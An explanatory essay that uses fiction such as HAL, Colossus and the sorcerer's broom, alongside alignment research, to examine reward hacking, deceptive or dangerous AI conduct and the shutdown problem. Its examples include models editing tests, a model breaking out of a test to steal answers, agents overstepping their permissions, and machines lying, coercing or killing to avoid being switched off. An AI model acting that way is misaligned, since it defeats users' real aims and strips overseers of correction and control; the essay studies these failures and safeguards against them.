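Some invented numbers show how the two rules come apart. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and puts the chance that it really is full at 0.999. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. More water would raise the chance to 0.9999, but it would also bring a 50% chance of a flood. The broom compares

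stop: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

keep pouring: 0.9999 × 1 = 0.9999

and keeps pouring. Mickey also counts the flood, so he would compare

stop: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

keep pouring: 0.9999 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.0001

and stop. The broom gains 0.0009 by pouring, while Mickey loses almost 5, which is more than five thousand times as much. Mickey would want the extra water only if the chance of a flood were below about one in 11,000. The broom would want it even if a flood were certain.

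The broom has a reason to keep adding pails, even though its objective offers nothing for extra ones and its score can never exceed 1, because it maximises the *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. A sensible broom is never completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always raise that probability a little. The gains shrink with every pail, but nothing in the objective outweighs them. Soares calls such a goal open-ended, and contrasts it with the limited task Mickey had in mind, in which the broom would fill the cauldron without trying too hard.

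This explanation is missing from "The Monkey's Paw". The broom floods the workshop because the actions that make a full cauldron slightly more certain also put water on the floor. Malice and bad luck play no part. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, says more generally that when a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may get a result they hate.

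Soares claims of the enchanted broom in Fantasia that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic." But the film would also fit a much simpler program that fetches a pail, empties it and repeats. That program has no objective, and Mickey could fix it by adding "until the cauldron is full". The same change wouldn't fix Soares's broom, which keeps working because it estimates that there is still some chance the cauldron isn't full. Since the film illustrates both programs equally well, the case for worrying about the more sophisticated one depends on Soares's calculation, which assumes that the broom is a maximiser, has time and water to spare, and has no penalty for effort.

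Mickey could change the last of these by charging the broom 0.001 for every pail. One more pail would then cost more than the 0.0009 it gains, and the broom would stop. This is a real improvement, but a cleverer broom might open a sluice and flood the workshop without using any pails. Mickey could instead let the broom accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It would then have no reason to insist on the flood, but a plan that floods the workshop would still be acceptable. MIRI treats "don't try too hard" and "avoid large side effects" as research problems because it is hard to say exactly what they mean. (Switching the broom off is a separate problem, since a broom that is off can't fill a cauldron.)

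In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, gave the best-known explanation of why it is hard to simply add the missing terms. He imagines a device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user could forbid that too, but would also have to specify how much her life matters compared with her health, the life of the dog that fetched the firemen, and so on.

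Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". This is true of the Outcome Pump, which can bring about almost anything that physics allows. A weaker device has fewer ways to go wrong. If it can only unlock doors, a user who asks it to get their mother out of a burning building doesn't need to rule out explosions.

### When the instructions are moral rules

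If no list of exceptions is long enough, a few general moral rules might seem to work better. Science fiction writers were trying out such rules by the 1940s. Isaac Asimov's robots obey three laws, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

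In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, will die unless they get selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool miles away, but a danger near the pool could destroy the robot. Speedy was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation, and Donovan gave his order casually, which made it weaker. As Speedy gets closer to the pool, its urge to retreat grows until it equals its urge to obey. Speedy then sings Gilbert and Sullivan as it circles the pool at that distance for hours.

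Asimov treats the laws as forces, and invented numbers can show how they balance. If the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 2 at any distance, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 20 divided by his distance from the pool in miles, the two are equal at ten miles. For a robot with ordinary self-preservation, the push might be only 10 divided by the distance, and the robot would get within five miles. A more urgent order, with a strength of 20, would bring Speedy within a mile.

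Speedy doesn't go in, even though the law about orders outranks the law about survival, because its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of applying them strictly in order. But strict ranking, the obvious remedy for HAL's conflicting instructions, would have served Donovan badly too. Speedy would have walked into the danger for a casual errand and might never have brought anything back. Donovan wanted the selenium because two lives depended on it, but he hadn't mentioned this. If Speedy had known, its first law would have settled the matter. Powell eventually brings that law into play by walking out into the deadly sunlight until Speedy has to come and save him.

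Unlike the broom, whose objective leaves out something its master values, Speedy has the right values for the job but lacks a fact. Its failure is also much less dramatic, since it does no damage and only leaves the job undone while the engineers run out of time.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the robots' only directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They arrive in an American town and offer their services free. They do all the work, and do it better than people could. Then they don't let people drive, use sharp tools or do anything else that might injure them. They treat anyone who is unhappy about this with drugs or brain surgery. The inventor built the robots because war had devastated his planet, and when he tries to destroy them, they operate on him so that he no longer wants to. At the end of the story, the hero sits with his hands folded and assures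 a robot that he is perfectly happy.

Unlike Mickey, who forgot to mention the floor, Williamson's inventor remembered safety, but his safety rule causes the harm. Soares's scoring example illustrates how this could happen. It subtracts 1,000,000 points for a death, which looks like a sensible precaution. Suppose a year of cooking at home carries a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident (an invented figure). The expected loss is 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 points, the same as the penalty for a flooded workshop. A machine that gives the pleasure of cooking fewer than 10 points will take away the stove, and one that gives it no points will do so however small the risk.

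Soares makes a similar complaint about Asimov's first law. A robot that strictly refused to allow harm through inaction would have to keep intervening to prevent the slightest risk of the slightest injury. If people meant the robot to apply the law loosely, its behavior would depend entirely on their own sense of when to apply it, which nobody has programmed.

Williamson's story is a good counterexample to the belief that a machine can do no harm if it only protects people. But the counterexample depends on the robots' odd idea of harm. They count a cut finger as harm but not a life without freedom, and they remove misery with surgery instead of asking what caused it. Almost any adult who heard the robots' directive would know that its author didn't mean this.

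### Do language models misread people?

The strongest objection to these stories is that a modern chatbot would also understand what the person meant. The broom and Williamson's robots are very good at their work but very bad at understanding people, and for decades it seemed natural to expect AI to master physical tasks before it understood people. Language models instead learned a great deal about what people mean before they could do much in the physical world.

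No request spells out everything the speaker means. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, borrow a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the answer is yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A friend asked to fetch coffee won't bring back raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, although nobody has ruled these out. People fill such gaps from shared experience, and language models can fill many of them from their training text.

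In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. He argued that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to align AI. He also discussed Soares's broom, and predicted that AI systems of the near future wouldn't fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks.

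The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from being moved by it. A confidence trickster understands very well what his victims want, but that doesn't make him act in their interest. Soares's talk already made this point by separating a system's model of the world from its objective. The broom might correctly predict that Mickey will be horrified by the flood, but that prediction belongs to its model of the world, along with its beliefs about buckets and stairs. Its objective still depends only on whether the cauldron is full, and Mickey's horror won't affect it unless somebody designs the system so that it does.

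Much of the argument between Barnett and MIRI has been about what MIRI's writers used to believe. Barnett says they expected it to be hard both to obtain a usable function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and to get an AI system to pursue it. He thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first problem, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask whether the outcome was good. He doesn't accuse MIRI's writers of thinking that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand people, though many readers thought he did. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger say that getting the system to care was always the hard part.

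Both sides can find support in the older texts. In Soares's account of the broom, the first difficulty is that Mickey left out terms he cared about, which sounds like the problem of writing the function. Yet in the same talk Soares says that human values are too complicated to code by hand and that machines will have to learn them. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objecting that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the Outcome Pump isn't even an AI and that his point was about how much has to go into what a machine *wants*, not about what it can predict.

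Barnett has the stronger argument on timing. He quotes Bensinger's admission that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that this had changed some of their views. He also found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were right, GPT-4's grasp of English should have put it close to being able to control the Earth's destiny, and it was not.

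If a program can query GPT-4 about whether an outcome is good, even a very short program now has access to a fairly rich account of human values. MIRI's side answered that a program could also telephone a stranger and ask the same question, and nobody would call that a solution to the alignment problem. This reply is fair if the adviser is outside the machine, because the machine would still need the goal of following the advice. A machine that maximised the adviser's approval might also search for the rare outcome that the adviser wrongly approves.

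But the telephone comparison doesn't fit a language model that acts for itself. A year later, Barnett clarified that he meant language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, as well as understanding them. The model then both gives the advice and acts on it. It has no separate scoring rule about cauldrons that anyone can point to, and its good behaviour is at least some evidence about what motivates it.

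Writers disagree about how much a model's friendly behavior reveals about its aims. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare a friendly AI model to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue it would be silly to think so without some specific sign of one. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by current methods will end up with aims very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can learn little from a model's friendly manner, because developers kept training the model until it had one.

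The cookie example is a good answer to anyone who thinks today's chatbots are all plotting murder, but a weaker answer to the point about training. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about why people bake. With a model, we know that training rewarded whatever the judges approved of. A model with the goal of helping would behave just like a model with the goal of winning approval, as long as the judges could see everything that mattered. To tell the two apart, we need cases where the judges can't see something that matters.

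### Passing the test and missing the point

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener doubted that anyone could write rules for a good translation, and proposed that an expert human translator teach the machine by correcting its exercises. Developers now do something similar when they train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which is one reason the models aren't as literal-minded as the broom. For other skills, they use automatic tests. If a model is learning to write software, for example, they can reward it when its code passes.

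An automatic test is also a written objective, and it has the same weakness as the order given to the broom. Developers want working software, but the test only gives a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) points out that a coding agent told to make software pass its tests might edit the tests. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Goodhart's law, which the paper cites, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

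Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Yudkowsky and Soares include this in their evidence. Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, from cheating to flattery, is recognisably human and also rare. They seem right that the behaviour is recognisably human, since schoolchildren cheat in tests without having alien minds. But the user is still left with software that doesn't work, even if a human might have cheated in the same way. Barnett and colleagues accept that the behaviour is a real concern and name reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks from AI.

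A more spectacular case came in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a test of its hacking skills broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, treats the episode as Goethe's poem come true. The comparison is fair in one respect, since stolen answers would have earned the score without doing the exercises that the score was there to measure. (The model had, admittedly, demonstrated that it could hack.)

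It isn't obvious that the model misunderstood anything in either case. Schneier and Raghavan separate two kinds of bad genie. One misreads the request, like an agent that is told "get me coffee" and buys a plantation. The other understands the request but causes harm in carrying it out, and they put the sorcerer's broom in this group. Elsewhere, they mention an agent that understood its user wanted a place in a full gym class and got one by cancelling other people's reservations.

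*AIs as Modern Genies* claims that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. This is too strong, given how well language models handle ordinary requests, and it may also be wrong about why AIs act against their users' wishes. An agent that cancels strangers' bookings may not realise that its user would object, or it may realise this and do it anyway. More common sense would prevent only the first kind of failure.

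Some evidence suggests the latter happens. Schneier and Raghavan mention research that found AI systems under pressure used tools their instructions forbade. A better grasp of unstated context wouldn't have helped, because the rule was explicit. This is close to what MIRI's side of the argument would predict, although the systems may simply have lost track of the rule while working on the task.

Nobody has a good general measure of how often agents behave like this. Schneier and Raghavan propose one, the "Genie coefficient", which would compare what an agent did with what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Testers would plant tempting shortcuts in realistic tasks, include some tasks that can't be done honestly, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also have to check that the agent did the work, since otherwise it could get a perfect score by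 refusing every request or asking endless questions. They would run the same model with different amounts of freedom to act, because an agent with no access to other people's reservations can't cancel them, however it interprets its instructions.

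## What do stories of computers in charge of ships and weapons show?

HAL could not have killed Frank Poole without control of a pod, whatever its motive was. A ship's designers can therefore limit the harm a computer could do by choosing what to connect it to, even without knowing its goals.

The delivery robot is a simpler example. Suppose it can deliver ten parcels a day if the depot door stays unlocked and nine if somebody locks it after each trip. A robot that controls the lock will leave the door unlocked, and thieves may empty the depot. A robot with the same objective but no control of the lock will deliver nine parcels. The robot's connections determine which actions it can take, and its objective determines which of those it prefers. A new connection may be very useful, but it can't make the robot's worst possible action less harmful.

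### HAL's connections

HAL watches the crew through cameras all over *Discovery*, listens through microphones, monitors the equipment and hears the radio traffic with Earth. It can steer the pods remotely, open and close doors, run the life support, navigate and point the antenna. It also talks to the crew, who mostly do as it suggests. Each of its harmful acts depends on one or two of these connections.

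| What HAL does | Connection it uses |
|---|---|
| Reports a fault that isn't there, which sends the astronauts outside | Its monitoring of the equipment, and its voice |
| Finds out about the plan to disconnect it | A camera with a view of the pod window (film); the radio (novel) |
| Kills Poole | Remote control of his pod |
| Kills the sleeping scientists | Life support (film); the airlocks (novel) |
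| Shuts Bowman out | The pod bay doors (film) |
| Apparently cuts the ship off from Earth | The steering of the antenna (novel) |

The designers could easily have removed some of these connections. An astronaut can fly a pod from inside, so HAL had little need to fly one. HAL's control of life support is harder to remove, because three of the crew are asleep and something has to keep them alive around the clock. Its voice is the hardest to remove, since a computer that can't report anything is of little use to a crew.

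But HAL first did harm by talking. It couldn't force anyone out to the antenna, and Bowman went because he believed what it told him. Even after the astronauts began to doubt HAL, Poole followed its suggestion and went out to put the unit back. If HAL had only been able to talk, it might still have got Poole into a dangerous place, but it couldn't have hit him with a pod once he was there.

### Colossus and the missiles

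In Jones's novel *Colossus*, and in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American president gives a computer in the Rocky Mountains irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons. In the film, the computer has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The idea has some logic, because nuclear weapons deter an enemy who believes they will be used, and an enemy who could sabotage the computer or frighten the president might not believe it. The designers therefore treat human interference as the danger and shut it out, but their defenses keep out Charles Forbin, who built the machine, as well as Soviet saboteurs.

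Colossus promptly discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. When the machines start exchanging messages that nobody can understand, the two leaders cut the link, and each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, but too late to save thousands of people. From then on Colossus gets most of what it demands, including cameras and microphones to monitor Forbin, and the death of Guardian's creator.

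Colossus had none of these extra powers on its first day. People gave it these powers because it could destroy cities if they refused. So a list of what a machine controls now can badly understate what it may control later, if even one item is valuable enough to bargain with.

In the film, Forbin works out that the computer has power only because it controls the missiles, and the two governments begin secretly replacing the detonation triggers with fakes. Colossus detects this and sets off two missiles, killing thousands more. The fakes would have been easy to install before the handover, when nobody needed the machine's permission to open a warhead.

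The story is a good argument against giving any machine sole and permanent command of such weapons, because a mistake in its objective or reasoning would then be permanent too. This argument doesn't depend on how likely the mistake is. But Jones made Colossus want to rule the world, so we can't use his plot to estimate how often a defence computer would develop that ambition. The plot also depends on the president keeping no veto. If Colossus could only have recommended a launch, Forbin could have safely left the link disconnected.

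### *WarGames* and the false attack

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military tests its missile crews with a launch order they believe is real, and 22% of them fail to carry it out, as Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) recounts. NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, then gives the job of launching the missiles to a computer called WOPR.

The crews' reluctance to launch does little to weaken deterrence, though the engineers assume it is a defect. If there were 1,000 missiles and crews refused at the rate found in the test, 780 would still fly on a genuine order, which is enough to deter anybody. The reluctance isn't much of a safeguard either, since 780 would also fly on a mistaken order. To prevent a nuclear war, a person needs to be high enough in the chain of command that one refusal stops all the missiles.

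David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for computer games, dials into WOPR by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, playing the Soviet side. The simulated attack appears on NORAD's screens, and the officers think it is real. After Lightman disconnects, WOPR keeps playing because it is trying to win and can't tell the game from a war. It shows the officers Soviet bombers and submarines that don't exist, and they raise the alert.

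Forbin knows what Colossus is doing but can't stop it. The officers at NORAD can still decide whether to retaliate, but they don't know what is happening, because they rely on pictures supplied by WOPR. Keeping a human in charge is little protection if the machine controls everything that the human sees. Stephen Falken, the scientist who created WOPR, persuades the officers to wait until the attack would have destroyed the bases on the target list. People at the bases then report that they are unharmed, which gives the officers information that doesn't come from WOPR.

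WOPR then tries to launch the missiles by guessing the codes. The officers are afraid to unplug it, because the system will fire everything if the computer shuts down, and the launch centres no longer have crews who could refuse. WOPR stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself, simulates every nuclear war it can think of, and concludes that nobody can win. The ending is satisfying, but it would be a poor safety measure because it depends on the computer learning the right lesson after it finds the codes and before it uses them.

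### Williams and Yampolskiy's scores for HAL

*Discovery* ought to be safer than either of these systems because it has two astronauts on board to supervise the computer, but they learn about the ship's condition mainly from HAL, and HAL's makers have told everyone that it can't be wrong. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a guide for people who install AI in larger systems, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) tried to rate this arrangement numerically. They used HAL as a worked example, alongside a robot vacuum cleaner and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech.

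For each thing that an AI controls, they imagine a human enemy taking control and doing as much damage as possible. This thought experiment is convenient because it requires no theory about the machine's goals. For the vacuum cleaner, they estimated about $200 in damage, mostly from upset furniture and the robot falling down the stairs. They later added a note about a similar robot that had caught the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, whom paramedics had to free. They admitted that this was more harm than they had thought possible, so the method depends on how inventive the imagined enemy is.

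For HAL, they estimated losses of $10 billion and four lives through life support, the same through navigation, and $5 billion through its conversations with the crew. They were right to count conversation, given what HAL's false report led to. But they left out the pods and the doors, which HAL used to kill Poole and shut out Bowman, and included navigation, which it never used against anyone. They also counted only the four people HAL killed, though it could have killed all five aboard *Discovery*.

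They also estimated how likely people were to catch a problem in time. HAL acts within milliseconds, while the astronauts examine it only every few weeks. On scales from 0 to 5, they gave HAL 1 for how well people can observe its internal workings and 0 for how easily people can correct it. The 0 seems too low, since Bowman disconnects HAL by hand and the ship keeps running.

Williams and Yampolskiy then rated the AI itself on four scales, each running from 0 to 3:

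- **Autonomy** runs from a simple controller (0), through an image classifier (1) and a program that learns by interacting with its surroundings (2), to a system that acts on motives of its own (3).
- **Goal complexity** runs from ordinary software (0), through basic optimisation (1) and a learner that finds subgoals and may cheat to raise its score (2), to a system that has instrumental goals and can hide what it is after (3).
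- **Escape potential** runs from none (0), through unwelcome shortcuts (1) and deliberate attempts to hack its surroundings (2), to the ability and drive to get through most security (3).
- **Anthropomorphism** runs from a calculator (0), through a machine with a name and a supposed personality (1) and one that also speaks or moves like a person (2), to one that people could mistake for a human however long they talked to it (3).

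They scored HAL twice, once with knowledge of the killings and once as people would have understood it before the voyage.

| Scale | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Escape potential | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1 | 2 |

The later scores reflect what HAL did. It made secret plans, killed people to avoid disconnection and broke protocol to defend itself. Its later score for goal complexity was still not a definite 3, because HAL didn't try to make itself more intelligent or hack into systems outside its control. The earlier scores reflect what people believed when HAL's engineers called it perfectly safe and nobody thought it could plot against the crew.

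HAL's design was the same both times, so the scores differ because of how much people had taken on trust. Escape potential changes most, and its original score of zero rested only on the engineers' assurance. The change in anthropomorphism is harder to justify, because HAL was already talking to the BBC before anything went wrong, and Amazon's Alexa is one of the paper's examples of level 2 because it talks.

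Even on the trusting scores, HAL had two 2s before the accident. Under Williams and Yampolskiy's rules, a 2 on any scale means that the operators should guard against the AI as they would against a weak human adversary, teach their staff about its hazards and set up an ethics board. A possible 3 calls for an air gap, which physically separates the computer from outside networks. That wouldn't have helped much on *Discovery*, because everyone HAL could hurt was on the ship with it.

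They recommended an easier way to shut HAL down and regular checks for odd behaviour, but were not sure that either would have prevented the accident. They said a main fault was the decision to give a machine whose inner workings nobody could see "complete unrestricted control of all aspects of the ship."

### *Discovery* and NASA's safety rules

NASA (2023) sets out technical requirements for any spacecraft that will carry its astronauts, and *Discovery* would meet only some of them.

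A second computer can catch a mistake by the first, as the identical 9000 on Earth does with HAL. NASA requires a spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, but warns that a similar backup can be useless when a system fails because of conditions that nobody anticipated. The backup may fail in those conditions too. A different kind of backup can work much better. For example, the Soyuz capsule can switch to a simpler ballistic re-entry if it loses its main attitude control.

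Two computers are much more likely to fail together if some of their failures have a shared cause. Suppose each fails on one voyage in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on about one voyage in a million. If one failure in ten comes from something they share, such as their orders, both will fail on about one voyage in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Clarke seems to have thought of this, since one of HAL's twins on Earth breaks down in the same way in the novel, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes.

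Another weakness of the twin is that its verdict has to reach the ship through the antenna, as would the commands of the computer on Earth that was going to take over from HAL. NASA describes the same mistake in a power system whose backups all run through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. A second HAL on board, like the one in the draft script at Archives Hub, could at least have talked to Bowman without the antenna.

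Bowman survives because HAL can't lock the emergency airlock. The airlock meets NASA's requirement that the crew can override automatic systems by hand whenever switching to manual control is safe. But Bowman has left his helmet behind, and in the dialogue reproduced on a University of Illinois course page, HAL tells him he will find the airlock "rather difficult" without it. He has to blow the door off his pod and cross a vacuum. NASA also requires that the crew can reach emergency equipment in the time they have, without tools, and a spare helmet in each pod would have been an easy way to comply.

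Another of NASA's rules might have saved Poole. When an uncrewed spacecraft is moving close to a crewed one, the people on board must be able at least to order it to stop, continue or back away. The pod that attacked Poole was empty, so Bowman should have had a stop button for it, and one that didn't work through HAL. (The film doesn't explain why HAL, having flown that pod by remote control, left Bowman in charge of the other one.)

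Bowman can also walk into the room that holds HAL's memory and remove it piece by piece, while HAL can only plead with him. NASA sensibly wants crews to have something like this, because it is very hard to prove that complicated software will never behave dangerously, and they need a way to limit the damage when it does. HAL's makers claimed to have the proof that NASA thinks engineers can rarely get. Their design did have one merit: Bowman could remove HAL's higher functions without stopping the automatic ones that kept the ship going.

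Shutting HAL down this way is slow. A single large switch would be quicker, but somebody might knock it by accident, and NASA also requires that no single operator error can cause a catastrophe. A switch under a cover that HAL doesn't control would be a reasonable compromise.

The worst flaw in *Discovery*'s design is how much authority it concentrates in HAL. In the novel, even manual control of the hibernation units requires HAL's agreement, so the crew can't use it to override HAL. Similarly, NASA doesn't count choosing among options offered by the automatic guidance as manual steering. It considers a separate flight control system that bypasses the failed one the most robust arrangement.

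Some functions should still be automated. NASA's software engineering handbook explains that the functions that keep a crew alive must work without help from Earth or from the crew, who may be absent or incapacitated. The three sleeping scientists couldn't regulate their own oxygen, and an astronaut who did it for them by hand would eventually have to sleep too. But the program that plays chess and reads lips doesn't have to control the system that regulates their oxygen. Williams and Yampolskiy think that ordinary software could run the life support, and such software wouldn't have made judgments about the mission.

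Engineers have long found these choices difficult. In a presentation on the history of its rules for crewed spacecraft, NASA lists fault tolerance and manual control among the few requirements that always cause the most trouble. Each safeguard adds weight, and the added complexity gives the spacecraft more ways to fail.

### Many copies and many accounts

HAL is a single machine in a room that Bowman can enter to shut it down. A present-day language model is a very large file of numbers, and its developer runs many copies of it in data centres. Stopping one copy doesn't stop the others. A company can stop all the copies on its own servers, but if it has published the file, other people can keep running the model on their own computers.

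Copies also make poor checks on each other. If a company asks a second copy of a model to review the first copy's work, the second copy, like HAL's twin, may well catch a random slip but is likely to share any fault that comes from training. A model from another developer is closer to the different kind of backup that NASA recommends, although developers train their models on much of the same text.

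The connections also differ. Some AI systems control machinery, but a typical agent acts through software accounts, such as an email inbox, a company's files or a means of payment. An administrator can cancel an account in seconds, much faster than anyone could rebuild *Discovery* with different doors. But it is harder to list everything an account gives access to. Anyone who controls an inbox can often reset the passwords of other accounts that use the address, so an agent could gain further connections, as Colossus did, but without threatening anybody.

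Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that the harm AI did was limited by the power people put directly in its control, though they expected this to change with more general systems. That limit can no longer be safely assumed. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems after finding a connection that nobody meant it to have. HAL acted against its crew using only what its builders had installed.

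## Would a machine with an assigned goal resist being switched off?

The systems a machine is connected to determine how it could resist being switched off, but not whether it would try. People who cite HAL usually mean that such a machine would try. There is also an argument for this conclusion that doesn't rely on fiction.

### The argument without the story

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a robot built to play chess. If somebody turns it off, it plays no more chess. That is a terrible outcome by the robot's own standards, so it will act to prevent it. Stuart Russell shortened the argument to the slogan that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Omohundro called tendencies like avoiding shutdown "drives", which *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, defines as tendencies that will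 be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future usually has a reason to stay in existence, because it can do more for the goal if it is still there. This holds even if the agent places no value on its own survival. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them do nearly everything else they want to do.

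Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. The machine takes whichever action it expects to score best on its objective.
2. The objective depends on what happens after the moment when people might switch the machine off.
3. The machine expects a lower score if it is off than if it is running.
4. It knows that people might switch it off, and it has some way to make this less likely.
5. Nothing else in the objective outweighs what it would gain by staying on.
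6. Therefore, it will try to stay on.

None of these steps involves fear, consciousness or a will to live. The slogan about coffee defends the third step, which is true of most tasks people would give a machine. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal requires the machine to keep running, the goal itself makes an early shutdown a loss. There are exceptions, such as a robot that expects a colleague to fetch the coffee just as well if it is switched off.

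The fifth step is easier to overlook. Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He also asks what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would lean towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but not, in general, towards survival. This result matters less for a machine like HAL, whose makers gave it a long mission rather than a random desire. *The Veto Variable* nevertheless concedes to Gallow that the argument shows only that a machine would have an incentive to resist being switched off, not that it would resist.

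### HAL's calculation

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what else the machine values. Suppose HAL's objective is 1 if the mission succeeds and 0 if it fails. HAL thinks the mission has a 0.8 chance of success if it resists disconnection and a 0.6 chance if it accepts. It compares

resist: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

accept: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

and resists. Now suppose that the objective also subtracts 1 for each death, and that resisting means killing four people:

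resist: 0.8 × 1 − 4 × 1 = −3.2

accept: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

With this penalty for deaths, HAL lets Bowman disconnect it. A much smaller penalty would have the same effect. Resisting gains HAL 0.2 but kills four people, so any penalty above 0.05 per death outweighs the gain. HAL would kill them for the mission only if it valued the mission more than twenty times as much as a life.

Gallow also points out that an attempt to resist can fail. If the crew would abandon the mission after a failed attempt, a HAL with no penalty for deaths should resist only if it has a better than 75% chance of succeeding, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

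However, a penalty for deaths only rules out killing. If HAL can stay on by telling Bowman a convincing lie about the antenna, nobody dies and the comparison is 0.8 against 0.6 again. The designers could also subtract points for lying, and then for jamming doors. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues against this approach because each penalty gives the machine a reason to search for a trick that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. The paper compares it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop the heating coil from burning the bread.

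The designers might do better to give HAL a broader goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that machines may have many goals, including respect for what people prefer, and that staying on can help with one goal but be worse for their goals overall. Suppose HAL gets an extra 0.5 for doing what the crew ask. If they ask it to shut down, accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and resisting only 0.8. The extra reward also discourages the lie, as long as the crew have already made up their minds. But if HAL can talk them out of asking, it keeps both rewards and scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so a machine that obeys orders may still have a reason to influence which orders it gets.

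Thorstad also objects to using the argument to predict human extinction. The prediction requires machines to resist shutdown in the particular cases where continuing would cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals a machine might have.

### The suspend button

In the MIRI talk about Mickey's broom, Soares tried to write an objective that would let Mickey switch the broom off. His first attempt adds a suspend button to the rule about the cauldron:

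button off: 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

button on: 1 if the broom is suspended, 0 if it isn't

This gives the broom a reason to care whether the button is pressed. Suppose it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.999 but can suspend itself with certainty. It expects 0.001 more reward if the button is pressed, so it will try to make Mickey press it, as Soares notes in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*. If the designers cut the reward for suspension to 0.5, the broom expects 0.499 less if the button is pressed and has a reason to keep Mickey away from the button.

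Soares and colleagues proved that this happens more generally. If a machine can give up some reward to make a button press less likely, there is always a reward for shutdown low enough to make that worthwhile. If it can give up some reward to make a press more likely, there is always a reward for shutdown high enough. In the second case, a machine that can't reach its own button might do something dreadful to frighten people into pressing it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) treats this problem as less serious and proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone.

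Soares's next attempt sets the two rewards equal. It adds a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = best expected score with the button off − best expected score with the button on

In the example, θ is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the broom expects 0.999 whether or not Mickey presses the button. It now has no reason to put effort into stopping or encouraging him.

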